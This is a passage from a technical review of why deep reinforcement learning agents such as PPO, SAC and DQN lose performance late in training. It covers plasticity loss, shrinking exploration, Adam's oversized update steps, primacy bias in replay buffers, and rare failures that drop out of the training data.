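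At each update, the method adds a small fraction of the number of eligible units to a counter for each layer. When the counter passes 1, the method replaces the least useful eligible unit and subtracts 1. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so adding it doesn't change what the next layer receives. The zero weights also make its usefulness zero, so the method protects each new unit from replacement for a set number of updates. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of $10^{-5}$, the method replaces about one unit every 200 updates.

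In the robot experiments, Dohare and colleagues combined continual backpropagation with an L2 penalty of $10^{-4}$, a tenth of the strength required when L2 was used alone. The combination prevented the decline in all three simulated robots. In the ant, it also kept most units active, preserved rank and held the average weight size nearly constant. Because these measures changed together, the experiment does not establish which change mattered most.

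Replacing units may not be enough by itself. ReDo, which selects units for replacement by a different rule, did much better than ordinary PPO on the ant when combined with L2 regularization, but its performance still declined and was worse than that of L2 regularization alone. Dohare and colleagues call this comparison preliminary.

### Damaged network or too little exploration?

More recent work suggests that the ant remedies may have worked for another reason. In tasks with continuous actions, such as the ant's joint movements, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve. The network sets the centre of the curve, and a learned standard deviation, $\sigma$, sets its width. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the agent tries a narrower range of actions.

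Grieco and colleagues repeated the changing-friction ant experiment with 100 seeds and recorded $\sigma$. Under ordinary PPO, $\sigma$ shrank as performance fell, while L2 regularization kept it larger, with or without continual backpropagation. They then trained ordinary PPO again but made $\sigma$ follow the path it had taken in the L2 runs. These agents earned about as much reward as the L2 agents, without a weight penalty or replacement of units.

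Grieco and colleagues also tested the final policies without random variation in their actions. The L2 agents and those with the copied $\sigma$ again performed equally well, but agents with continual backpropagation and L2 scored 20% lower. The original comparison included this random variation, so differences in $\sigma$ could have influenced which remedy looked best.

The result weakens the case that dormant units caused the ant's decline. It also exposes a problem with using reward to measure plasticity, since an agent may adapt poorly either because its network can't learn or because it tries too narrow a range of actions to learn anything useful. Grieco and colleagues found an example when they locked one joint of a trained simulated robot arm, which then had to find new ways of reaching its targets. With $\sigma$ restored to its initial value, the policy solved the new task within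 100 rounds of training, without any repair to the network's weights. Policies that kept their small $\sigma$ adapted much less well.

Even so, controlling $\sigma$ did not fully separate collapse from failure to adapt. When Grieco and colleagues let $\sigma$ shrink as usual but lowered the learning rate with it, the ant no longer collapsed, but its reward stagnated at slightly more than half that of the better methods.

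Shrinking $\sigma$ cannot explain the Atari collapses, because Atari agents choose from a fixed list of actions and have no $\sigma$. Their collapsed policies were also spread too widely across actions. The capacity test trains networks on fixed data, so poor exploration during the test can't account for its results. Damaged features remain the better explanation for the Atari runs, while the ant's decline may be due more to lost exploration.

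In another intervention, McCutcheon and colleagues had their simulated ants collect more data before each round of training. This delayed both the collapse and the build-up of dormant units in 15 runs. The result does not show whether the dormant units cause the collapse or the larger batches slow two separate processes.

### Plasticity loss early in training

Bordne and Biedenkapp found that loss of plasticity in soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns from a replay buffer with a bootstrapped critic, was worse early in training than late. One might expect the reverse if gradual loss of plasticity caused late collapses. They trained agents on three simulated movement tasks for a million steps, with five seeds per setting, and added different amounts of random noise to the agents' observations or actions.

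In the two harder tasks, under the strongest observation noise, the critic lost the most plasticity very early in training, and the noise made the loss worse. On the four-legged running task, most agents that never improved on random behaviour had suffered a catastrophic loss of plasticity. This looks much more like a failure to learn than a late collapse, because those agents had no skill to lose.

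The connection was weaker on other tasks. Humanoid walkers often failed under strong noise after only mild plasticity loss. On the easiest task, noise tended to preserve plasticity. Agents with less plastic critics scored slightly better on that task on average, so a low plasticity score is compatible with good performance.

In the most severe failure, ordinary SAC's value estimates on the four-legged task grew out of control under strong observation noise, and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that unstable value learning was the dominant problem in the most difficult settings, while loss of plasticity alone tended to cause gradual declines. Value estimates did not grow comparably on the humanoid task, so their conclusion rests mainly on one task.

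These results show that a loss of plasticity is not enough to predict a late collapse, because an agent can lose much of its plasticity early and never learn, or lose some and still do well. They do not refute Moalla and colleagues' account. SAC and PPO learn from different data, and Bordne and Biedenkapp probed the critic instead of the policy and did not design their runs to follow an agent past a long plateau.

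### Larger and normalized networks

Moalla and colleagues used the small networks that were standard for these tasks, without normalization layers. These layers rescale a network's internal signals to keep them in a steady range, so they might stop the growth that begins the damage. Modern language models are also far larger than these networks.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether model size and normalization prevent loss of plasticity. They trained language models with layer normalization and 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language. After each full cycle, the team trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

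All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but larger ones took longer to reach that point. Models with 5 million and 12 million parameters began to get worse after the first cycle, and the one with 83 million after the seventh. The number of language blocks before the decline grew roughly as

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. Extending this curve suggests that a model with a billion parameters would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens. That is more than three times the size of the largest model tested, and the fit was imperfect even within the tested range.

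Models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters lost plasticity even without abrupt changes of language, when they trained on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages. This is relevant to late collapse on a fixed task, although a reinforcement learning agent's data change even when its task does not.

The internal measures were again unreliable. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, average weight size fell for 12 cycles after learning had begun to slow.

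These models learned to predict text without reinforcement learning, and the test measured how efficiently they learned a new language. The experiment is good evidence that large, normalized networks can lose plasticity, but it does not show that they lose a skill they are still being trained on.

Making a network larger by adding layers can also worsen plasticity loss in reinforcement learning. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found more dormant units, lower feature rank and much lower returns in deeper networks than in shallow ones. These lower returns are different from a late collapse, in which an agent first performs well.

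The type of normalization also matters. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that layer normalization mainly prevented value estimates from growing out of control and still allowed some loss of plasticity. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) shows that batch normalization can itself cause a collapse in PPO. Batch normalization rescales signals with statistics from the current batch during training but with stored averages when the agent acts. The policy that collects data can therefore differ from the policy that PPO updates, even when both have the same weights. In the paper's experiments, this mismatch grew until performance suddenly collapsed, and correcting it made batch normalization competitive with methods that avoid the problem.

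## Update steps that become too large

A policy can also collapse because an update moves it too far. Practitioners usually pick a learning rate that works while the agent is improving, but that rate can be unsafe on the plateau. The optimizer may begin to take steps several times larger than the learning rate. Once the policy is nearly deterministic, a step of the same size also changes it much more than it did earlier.

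An oversized update step can lower performance directly, unlike a loss of plasticity. If the agent is already near its best performance, a large change can improve it only slightly but can make it much worse.

### How Adam's steps outgrow the learning rate

Adam computes each weight's step from two running averages, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

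It then updates the weight:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, a steady gradient of almost any size moves the weight by about one learning rate per update.

The factors $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ correct for the fact that both averages start at zero. They limit the first step to one learning rate. But $t$ counts updates from the start of training, so after several thousand updates both factors are close to 1 and the correction has almost no effect. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adam on Local Time* that a sudden jump in the gradient late in training leaves both averages too small, much as they are at the start, but the correction no longer limits the step.

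Suppose a weight's gradient has been close to zero for a long time and then jumps to a constant value. By default, $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.999, so the average in the numerator catches up within a few dozen updates, while the one in the denominator takes thousands. After $n$ updates, the size of the step in learning rates is

$$\frac{1-0.9^n}{\sqrt{1-0.999^n}}.$$

If both decay rates have the same value $\beta$, the step is $\sqrt{1-\beta^n}$ instead, which never exceeds 1.

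| Updates since the jump | Default rates (0.9 and 0.999) | Equal rates (both 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.00 |

With the default rates, the step peaks at the twelfth update. The absolute size of the new gradient doesn't matter, so even a small gradient can cause a large step if the earlier ones were much smaller.

Steps can also become large when the gradient doesn't start near zero. Ellis and colleagues derive a formula for a gradient that grows by any factor. With the default rates, it gives a peak step of about 5.2 times the learning rate when the gradient grows tenfold and 1.9 times when it doubles. Such increases are plausible in PPO because every new batch of data changes the objective, and Ellis and colleagues found significant increases in gradient size after changes of this kind. But real gradients also fluctuate,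 and opposing ones partly cancel in the numerator, so actual steps are often smaller than in the example.

### Does changing Adam prevent the collapse?

In *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dohare, Lan and Mahmood showed that PPO's performance can collapse in longer runs. They pointed to the sudden, large weight changes Adam makes when the data shifts, and proposed setting Adam's two decay rates equal.

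Later results with equal rates are mixed. On the ant with changing friction, equal rates delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Ellis and colleagues trained PPO for a billion steps on Craftax-Classic, a survival game, and found no significant difference between equal and default rates. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (Yuwono, Gan and Christopher, 2024), a student project, used PPO to drive a simulated car. With the default rates, the agent reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 steps and became unstable after 600,000. With both rates at 0.99, it passed 700 in under 100,000 steps and then quickly collapsed. This is weak evidence, but it shows that an agent can still collapse with equal rates.

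One possible reason is that equal rates shrink the largest step much more than they shrink the total movement. Suppose a weight gets a single large gradient, with near-zero gradients before and after it. With the default rates, the first step is 3.2 learning rates, and the momentum stored in $m_t$ carries the weight about 32 learning rates in total. With both rates at 0.99, the first step is only 0.1 learning rates, but the momentum fades more slowly, so the total is still about 20.

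Ellis and colleagues propose a different fix, Adam-Rel, which resets $t$ to zero whenever the objective changes but keeps both averages. After a very large jump in the gradient, the step stays near one learning rate. If the gradient has not changed, resetting $t$ makes steps smaller than usual, about 0.32 learning rates at first and 0.15 after a dozen updates.

Adam-Rel beat ordinary Adam with PPO on both Atari and Craftax. With DQN, which learns action values from a replay buffer, it reached 65.7% of human performance on a ten-game Atari benchmark, against 28.8% with ordinary Adam. Clearing the averages as well as resetting $t$ made results worse than ordinary Adam. These scores show better learning but don't show whether late collapses became less common. Part of the gain with PPO may come from smaller steps alone, since PPO often makes only about 16 updates before $t$ returns to zero.

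*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* gives more direct evidence that policy changes grow as performance declines. PPO agents trained with Adam on four simulated robot tasks for 30 million steps, with 30 runs per task. As the average return fell, the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that had collected the data rose, even though the learning rate was falling towards zero throughout the run. When every weight was confined to a fixed range, the KL divergence stayed small and the agents kept improving.

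The averages do not show whether the large policy changes came before the decline in each run. Confining the weights also reduced the share of saturated units, which are stuck near the limits of their output, so the benefit may not come from smaller policy changes alone. Moalla and colleagues likewise found that optimizer changes did not reliably prevent PPO's collapse on Atari.

### The same step in a narrower policy

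Even if the optimizer's steps stay the same size, their effect on the policy can grow. Consider a policy that draws an action from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If an update shifts the mean by $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A shift of 0.05 in the mean action gives a KL divergence of 0.005 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, but 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.05. If a robot has eight joints and each shifts by this amount at the smaller $\sigma$, the divergences add up to 4.

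The robot's average movement changes equally in both cases, but the agent's data cover the new behaviour less well when $\sigma$ is small. A policy with a $\sigma$ of 0.05 has mostly tried actions within 0.1 of its mean, so a few such shifts can take it to actions it has hardly tried recently. The advantages it estimated from the old data are then unreliable for those actions.

PPO's clipping doesn't reliably prevent overly large updates. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* notes that clipping removes an action's gradient only after its probability ratio has crossed the limit, so one large step can carry the ratio far past it. For an action one standard deviation ($\sigma$) from the mean, shifting the mean toward the action by 0.05 gives a ratio of 1.10 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, which is within the usual limit of 1.2, but 1.65 when $\sigma$ is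 0.05.

Grieco and colleagues prove that narrowing a policy also makes PPO's objective steeper and more sharply curved. The reason is easiest to see with a single action $a$ and mean $\mu$, where

$$\log \pi(a) = -\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The slope of the action's log-probability with respect to $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Sampled actions typically lie about $\sigma$ from the mean, so the slope's size is around $1/\sigma$. The curvature has size $1/\sigma^2$.

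For a full network, their first theorem bounds the expected size of the gradient $\bar g$ over a batch of $N$ samples:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar g \rVert \;\geq\; \frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{4K\sqrt{2N}}\;\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert J \rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ is the value of $\sigma$ for the policy that collected the data, and $J$ measures how strongly the mean action responds to each weight. The factor $\kappa$ compares PPO's squared gradients with those of the log-probability, and $K$ limits how uneven the gradient sizes can be. When $\sigma$ and $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ are about equal, the bound grows as $1/\sigma$. Under similar conditions, the steepest curvature, or sharpness, grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. Plain gradient descent generally becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so a tenfold fall in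 $\sigma$ can make the largest safe learning rate 100 times smaller.

A third theorem shows that as $\sigma$ approaches zero, nearly all of the curvature lies in at most $nN$ directions, where $n$ is the number of action dimensions. When the network is large and the batch is small, a few directions are very steep and many are flat. With a large batch, $nN$ can exceed the number of weights, which makes the bound uninformative.

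The first bound would be weak if $\kappa$ shrank along with $\sigma$, for example because advantages shrank as the policy narrowed. Grieco and colleagues tracked $\kappa$ and $K$ while training a simulated robot arm, and neither collapsed nor grew without limit. Over 30 seeds, they also reset $\sigma$ to its initial value every 500 rounds of training. Between resets, the gradient grew slightly faster than $1/\sigma$ and the sharpness grew roughly as $1/\sigma^2$. Since each reset changed $\sigma$ abruptly and left the rest of the network unchanged, this is good evidence that $\sigma$ itself causes the growth.

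If $\sigma$ shrinks smoothly, Adam's division largely cancels the growth in the gradient. But it does not adjust the step for the sharper curvature, so a step of ordinary size can still be too large.

This explanation fits the two changes that prevented the ant's collapse, a wider $\sigma$ and a learning rate that shrank with $\sigma$, because both limit the size of each step relative to the width of the policy. The lower learning rate is weaker evidence for this explanation, since it also slows every other kind of damage to the network.

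### Committing to an action too soon

Large steps can also make a policy narrow in the first place. In *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) used REINFORCE to train an agent at 800 randomly chosen step sizes. The agent moved in a simple two-dimensional world with a nearby goal worth 1 point and a distant one worth 10.

Agents trained with steps smaller than the best size learned slowly but usually succeeded. With steps just above that size, the chance of finding a near-optimal policy dropped sharply, and the same drop occurred with PPO. Larger steps reduced the policy's entropy faster, and the failed runs got stuck at low entropy, where they explored too little to find a better policy.

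This mostly explains why an agent fails to improve, since an agent stuck on the nearby goal never had a better policy to lose. But Jordan and colleagues also found that large steps temporarily worsened performance in both successful and failed runs, and the evidence suggests that agents could recover if their entropy stayed high enough. Some runs found a near-optimal policy and then got worse with further training. Low entropy could therefore help explain why a drop in performance lasts, even when something else caused it. It does not explain every failure, because some neural network policies also failed with small steps.

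A nearly deterministic policy may also trigger Adam's oversized steps in agents that choose from a list of actions. Suppose a policy picks one action 99.9% of the time. When it does, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that action's score is only 0.001. When it picks any other action, the gradient with respect to the same score is −0.999, almost a thousand times larger in magnitude. Averaging over a batch reduces the jump, but the result is still close to the pattern that produces Adam's biggest steps, in which a large gradient suddenly follows many tiny ones.

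### A brief spike in the learning rate

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, tested how a short burst of large updates affects an agent. They trained agents to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, run. In their standard protocol, they multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps, 30% of the way through training.

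PPO collapsed after the spike and did not recover, while SAC and TD3, which both learn from a replay buffer, stayed stable. All three had been earning similar returns before the spike. A few oversized steps can therefore ruin a PPO agent for the rest of a run, even without further disturbance. The comparison does not measure how often such steps arise on their own, but in the idealized Adam example the step stays above five learning rates for 36 updates, so the disturbance is not far outside what the optimizer could produce.

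The replay buffer may explain the difference. After a bad update, PPO's next batch comes entirely from the damaged policy, whereas SAC and TD3 can still learn from good behaviour recorded earlier. Their resistance to collapse doesn't seem to depend on keeping the policy random, because TD3 trains a deterministic policy and adds exploration noise only when collecting data. TD3 improves that policy by following the critic's estimates, so it avoids the $1/\sigma$ growth in PPO's gradients.

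Zhang and colleagues also varied when they disturbed training. Agents often recovered from disturbances in the first 10% to 30% of a run, while disturbances at 70% to 90% frequently caused lasting collapse. This fits the idea that a step can become unsafe as training continues. However, an agent disturbed at 90% has only a tenth of the run left to recover, so some of the later collapses might have been temporary in a longer run.

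### Large steps and noisy data

Steps that are too large for the quality of the data can also limit performance without causing a collapse. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO* treats each round of data collection and training as one large step. The step's size is how far the policy moves in that round, and its noise is the error from estimating the objective with a limited sample. If the step is too large given the noise, the policy keeps bouncing around a good solution instead of settling on it.

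The study tested this on 512 simulated robot bodies, using a variant of PPO that limits how far the policy moves from an average of its recent versions. A longer average, which reaches further back, restricts the policy more. With a short average, performance levelled off early, but the policy kept changing a lot. Lengthening the average after performance had levelled off let the agent resume learning and match agents trained with the long average from the start. Shortening it in a well-performing agent made performance drop to the level reached with a short average.

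In this last result, the agent's performance does fall from a high level, but only to another plateau. The recovery in the opposite experiment suggests that such a policy can still learn, so reducing the step may be enough to restore it. In the spike experiment, by contrast, PPO did not recover after the learning rate returned to normal. Tuning the learning rate within each round could not compensate for a policy that moved too far between rounds.

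The best update size also depends on how long training lasts. In runs of 100 million to 10 billion steps, longer runs did best with more data for each unit of KL divergence. A setting that performs best in a short run can therefore be too aggressive for a long one.

Running more copies of the environment in parallel reduces the noise and makes the policy move less for a given amount of data. In the study's tests on Kinetix, a large set of randomly generated physics tasks, performance with about 2,000 copies levelled off early and then began to decline. With more than a million copies, spread over 128 graphics processors, it kept improving up to a trillion steps. Part of the gain may come from better coverage of the tasks, because nearly every copy runs a different one. The tasks gave frequent rewards, and the study does not establish whether the results hold where rewards are rare.

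### What a lower learning rate costs

Lowering the learning rate on a fixed schedule doesn't always prevent collapse, because the schedule doesn't account for how quickly the policy narrows. The performance of the four simulated robots declined while their learning rate was falling.

Grieco and colleagues tied the rate to the policy's width with

$$\eta_t = \eta_0\,\sigma_t^2,$$

so a policy with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 learns at a hundredth of the rate it would have at a $\sigma$ of 1. This is the rule that stopped the ant's collapse but left its reward stagnating. The floor's friction kept changing, so the ant had to keep relearning how to walk, and its learning rate was by then very low. The narrow policy may have held it back as well, since it also limited what the ant tried.

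Widening the policy again is an alternative when the task changes, as it was for the simulated arm with a locked joint. Grieco and colleagues also tested some of those retrained policies on a real arm, using 50 target positions. The score combined errors in position and orientation, with higher scores being better. The policy with $\sigma$ reset averaged 0.045, while policies without the reset averaged about −0.01, with or without a bonus for high entropy. The retraining took place in simulation, so the real arm never made the wider range of trial movements. An agent that learns while in service would have to make them on real equipment.

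## Early data that count too much and failures that are forgotten

An agent's training data can cause trouble even when every update is a safe size. Some agents train so heavily on their first experiences that they can't make proper use of later ones, a fault researchers call primacy bias. Successful agents, by contrast, fail so rarely that failures almost disappear from their training data, and they may gradually start making mistakes again that they had learned to avoid.

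### Primacy bias

A replay buffer that never discards anything gives early data a head start. Suppose that after every step, training draws a random batch of $B$ transitions (single steps of experience) from everything stored so far. By step $T$, it has drawn a transition from step $t$ about

$$B \ln\frac{T}{t}$$

times on average. With batches of 256 and a million steps, that is about 1,770 times for a transition from step 1,000 and about 180 times for one from step 500,000. Many agents make several updates per step to get more out of their data, which multiplies both numbers.

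Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 transitions, they updated it 100,000 times on those alone, then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. Penalizing large weights did not help at any of the 11 strengths they tried. Runaway value estimates could produce the same failure, so the experiment doesn't prove that overfitting was the cause.

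In a second, less artificial experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized agent, which quickly approached the best achievable performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from them.

This suggests reinitializing some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, Nikishin and colleagues reset all layers every 200,000 steps. The table gives scores across ten simulated movement tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results.

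| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Agents without resets got worse as they made more updates on the same data, while agents with resets tolerated even 256 updates per step fairly well. At one update per step, resets seemed to do harm, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Primacy bias is therefore probably not a serious problem for every agent. It was essential to keep the buffer through each reset. When the team emptied it in a related agent that learned from images, that agent had to start almost from scratch.

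### Why early data mostly set a ceiling

The agents in these experiments did badly from early on, so they never performed well enough to show a late collapse. Early data also make up a shrinking share of each batch as the buffer grows. The first 1,000 transitions are only 0.1% of a buffer of one million, so they can do little new damage late in training, and any harm they did should have shown up much sooner.

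*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) describes another way an agent can fail to use good data. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many linked rooms, an agent got stuck at 6,600 points although its replay buffer contained experience from beyond that point. A copy of the agent, trained separately and starting every episode where the first had got stuck, reached scores of up to 14,500. Training on one part of the game made the network's value predictions worse in other parts, so a single network could not learn from the new experience without damaging the behaviour that led there. Across the Atari games, using a separate copy improved the median score by 25%, while doubling the training time improved it by only 3.3%. This interference also explains why an agent stops improving better than it explains why performance later collapses.

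Primacy bias could still contribute to a late fall, for example after a restart. If an operator resumes training from a good checkpoint with an empty buffer, the agent may make thousands of updates on the first few hundred transitions it collects. That would resemble the heavy early training described above, except that this agent would already have a skill to lose. This is an inference, since Nikishin and colleagues began with an untrained network.

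A large store of old data can also slow recovery from damage that has another cause. If an agent with a million stored transitions suddenly gets worse and then collects 10,000 more, only about 1% of each batch will come from its current behaviour. Occasional successes in the data are not always enough to rescue a collapsed agent. In another experiment by Nikishin and colleagues, an agent learning to swing up a simulated pole from images stayed near zero reward, even though roughly 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. With resets, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy.

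*AltNet* provides the closest evidence of a late decline. It trained a four-legged agent with regular resets, then stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, when most of the improvement was over. Performance declined even though the agent kept its full replay buffer. But resets also revive dormant units and shrink large weights, so the decline does not show that early data were the cause. In a further test on the simulated ant, PPO reached a moderate level and then got worse within 10 million steps, while a version with regular resets reached nearly twice the reward and kept it. PPO discards its data after each round of training, so repeated use of old data cannot explain that decline, which points towards damage to the network.

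### Resetting an agent that is in use

After a full reset, the agent performs like an untrained one until it relearns its task. On a simulated running task, with 32 updates per step and a full buffer, relearning took a few thousand steps. For a robot that makes 20 decisions per second, 4,000 steps take more than three minutes, during which it could damage itself or its surroundings. Recovery takes longer with fewer updates per step. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new network on stored data before it acts again.

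*AltNet* builds this into training by keeping two networks that share a replay buffer, one acting while the other learns from the stored experience. At regular intervals, the method resets the acting network and switches their roles, so a network never acts right after being reset. On four simulated movement tasks, average return over the whole run was 38% higher than with ordinary SAC and 12% higher than with ordinary resets, and the sharp drops after each reset disappeared. The method worked about as well when the two networks together were no larger than a single SAC network.

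The approach still needs a lot of stored experience, and performance got worse when the buffer held only 400,000 transitions instead of a million. Each switch also hands control to a policy that has never controlled the system. The new policy has had time to train, but it may be worse than the one it replaces. With one update per step, switches happen every 100,000 steps, and an operator would want to test the new policy before each one.

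Another option is to leave the network alone and change which data it trains on. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, point out that after $k$ episodes, the newest one makes up only $1/k$ of a buffer that keeps everything. Its contribution to the gradient shrinks at the same rate. Their proof isolates this effect only for the last step of an episode, because bootstrapped targets also change at earlier steps. To compensate, they draw each transition with a probability proportional to

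$$w_i = \max\left(w_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{\text{age}_i}{A}\right),$$

so its weight falls steadily with age until it reaches a floor, $w_{\min}$. The constant $A$ sets how fast.

This method, sample weight decay, improved typical scores by 13.7% to 30.1% in tests by Wu and colleagues. The largest gain came on a humanoid running task with five updates per step. Favouring old data instead gave worse results than drawing all data equally. Sample weight decay never interrupts the agent's work, but it makes old failures even rarer in training. With a minimum weight of 0.1, training draws an old failure a tenth as often as a new transition. Wu and colleagues measured return and plasticity but did not track rare failures, so they could not tell whether the method made agents more likely to forget them.

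### How failures disappear from the data

Suppose a replay buffer holds the latest 1,000 episodes, each lasting 1,000 steps, and a failure can happen only on the last step. The buffer contains 500 failure endings if half the episodes fail, but an average of one if one in 1,000 fails. The table shows how often a random batch of 256 transitions includes a failure ending.

| Failure rate | Average failures in buffer | Average updates per failure drawn | Chance of no failures in buffer |
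|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 8 | practically zero |
| 1% | 10 | 390 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3,900 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 39,000 | 90% |

PPO doesn't keep old data in a replay buffer. If it collects 2,048 steps at a time, or about two such episodes, and one episode in 1,000 fails, only about one batch in 500 contains a failure.

In a neural network, updates from ordinary successful steps can gradually change what the agent does near danger. Frequent failures correct any errors this introduces, but once failures are rare, an error can grow for thousands of updates before anything corrects it. Rare failures would do no harm if the agent stored a separate value for every situation and action, because its low estimate for a dangerous action would not change.

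*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a simple game. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but it falls off if it climbs too far. The best policy is to climb to a certain point and then turn back. DQN quickly learned to do this, but with further training it collapsed to always moving uphill. The reward explains the direction of the collapse, because each safe step uphill earns more reward than the last. In a simulated pole-balancing task, DQN's failure rate levelled off but never reached zero.

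### Continued learning brings failures back

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that played Pong and received a large penalty whenever it tried to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. A separate program blocked these moves, so the researchers could count attempts without letting them succeed. The rate of attempts fell from about one in 166 observations early on to about one in 100,000 later, but it never reached zero. The agent used A3C, which learns only from fresh data, so it had no stored failures to learn from.

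The researchers then compared agents that continued learning with agents whose learning rate they had set to zero. They also tested whether random choices were to blame by making some agents always take their most probable action.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode at zero learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
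| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent kept attempting forbidden moves after the randomness was removed, but almost stopped when the learning rate was set to zero. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten. This is strong evidence that continued learning caused most of the attempts, but weaker evidence that missing failures were the reason, because a zero learning rate stops every kind of harmful update.

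In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) tested the role of the data more directly. They trained agents to drive fast laps in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing game, with penalties for leaving the track. A lap took about 1,200 steps, and a good driver seldom left the track, so such incidents became very rare in the replay buffer. With ordinary sampling, the agents alternated between periods of staying on the track and periods of cutting corners and collecting penalties.

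The team then stored these incidents and the seconds leading up to them in a separate table, and drew 1% of the training data from it, or two or three examples in each batch of 256. Late in training, 88.9% of the policies they tested finished without a penalty, compared with 74.7% under ordinary sampling. The worst run with the table stayed on the track more reliably than the best run without it. With the table, the average best lap was about 0.15 seconds slower, on laps of nearly two minutes. Because the main change was in what the agent trained on, this is the best evidence here that missing failures cause relapses. They aren't the whole explanation, since 11% of policies still left the track.

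The normal score may not reveal this kind of forgetting. In a maze with spikes near the start, Kompella and colleagues started every training episode in the same corner but sometimes tested agents from a nearby square. Agents with ordinary sampling learned early to finish from that square too, but later lost the ability. Prioritized replay, which favours transitions that the agent predicts badly, did not prevent the loss. Once an agent predicts a failure well, this method is unlikely to replay it, even if the policy later changes.

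### Replaying failures is not always enough

Some attempts to keep failures in the data have not worked. Lipton and colleagues tried training DQN on catastrophic states more often, but saw no improvement. What helped was a second network, a fear model, that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. They trained it on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states and subtracted its estimate from DQN's usual target:

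$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $F$ is the estimated probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On the hill, agents with a fear model soon stopped falling off. On the pole-balancing task, the warning had to come early. In unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave a warning only five moves before the pole fell, which was too late to prevent the fall.

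An agent may therefore need to train on both failures and the steps leading up to them, when it can still prevent them. The racing table contained those steps. However, the fear model also adds a penalty that the original task does not have, so its success can't show that forgetting was the only problem.

Ferguson and Law (2018) had a similar disappointment with PPO in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*. Their simulated car still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps, so they began some later episodes from the starting positions of episodes that had ended badly. The agent drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. That average reflects both crashes avoided and targets reached later or not at all, so the agent may have become safer without scoring better.

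Forgotten failures can explain why an agent falls from a high level of performance, which primacy bias mostly cannot, but they are less able to explain why the fall lasts. When the agent starts failing again, new failures enter its data and should teach it to avoid them, as seems to have happened repeatedly in the racing game. A large buffer may delay this, since after ten failures in the example above, training would draw one of them only about once in 390 updates. But for the agent to keep performing badly, something else must prevent it from relearning, such as a loss of plasticity or a policy so poor that it never reaches a reward.

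### Bursting in adaptive control

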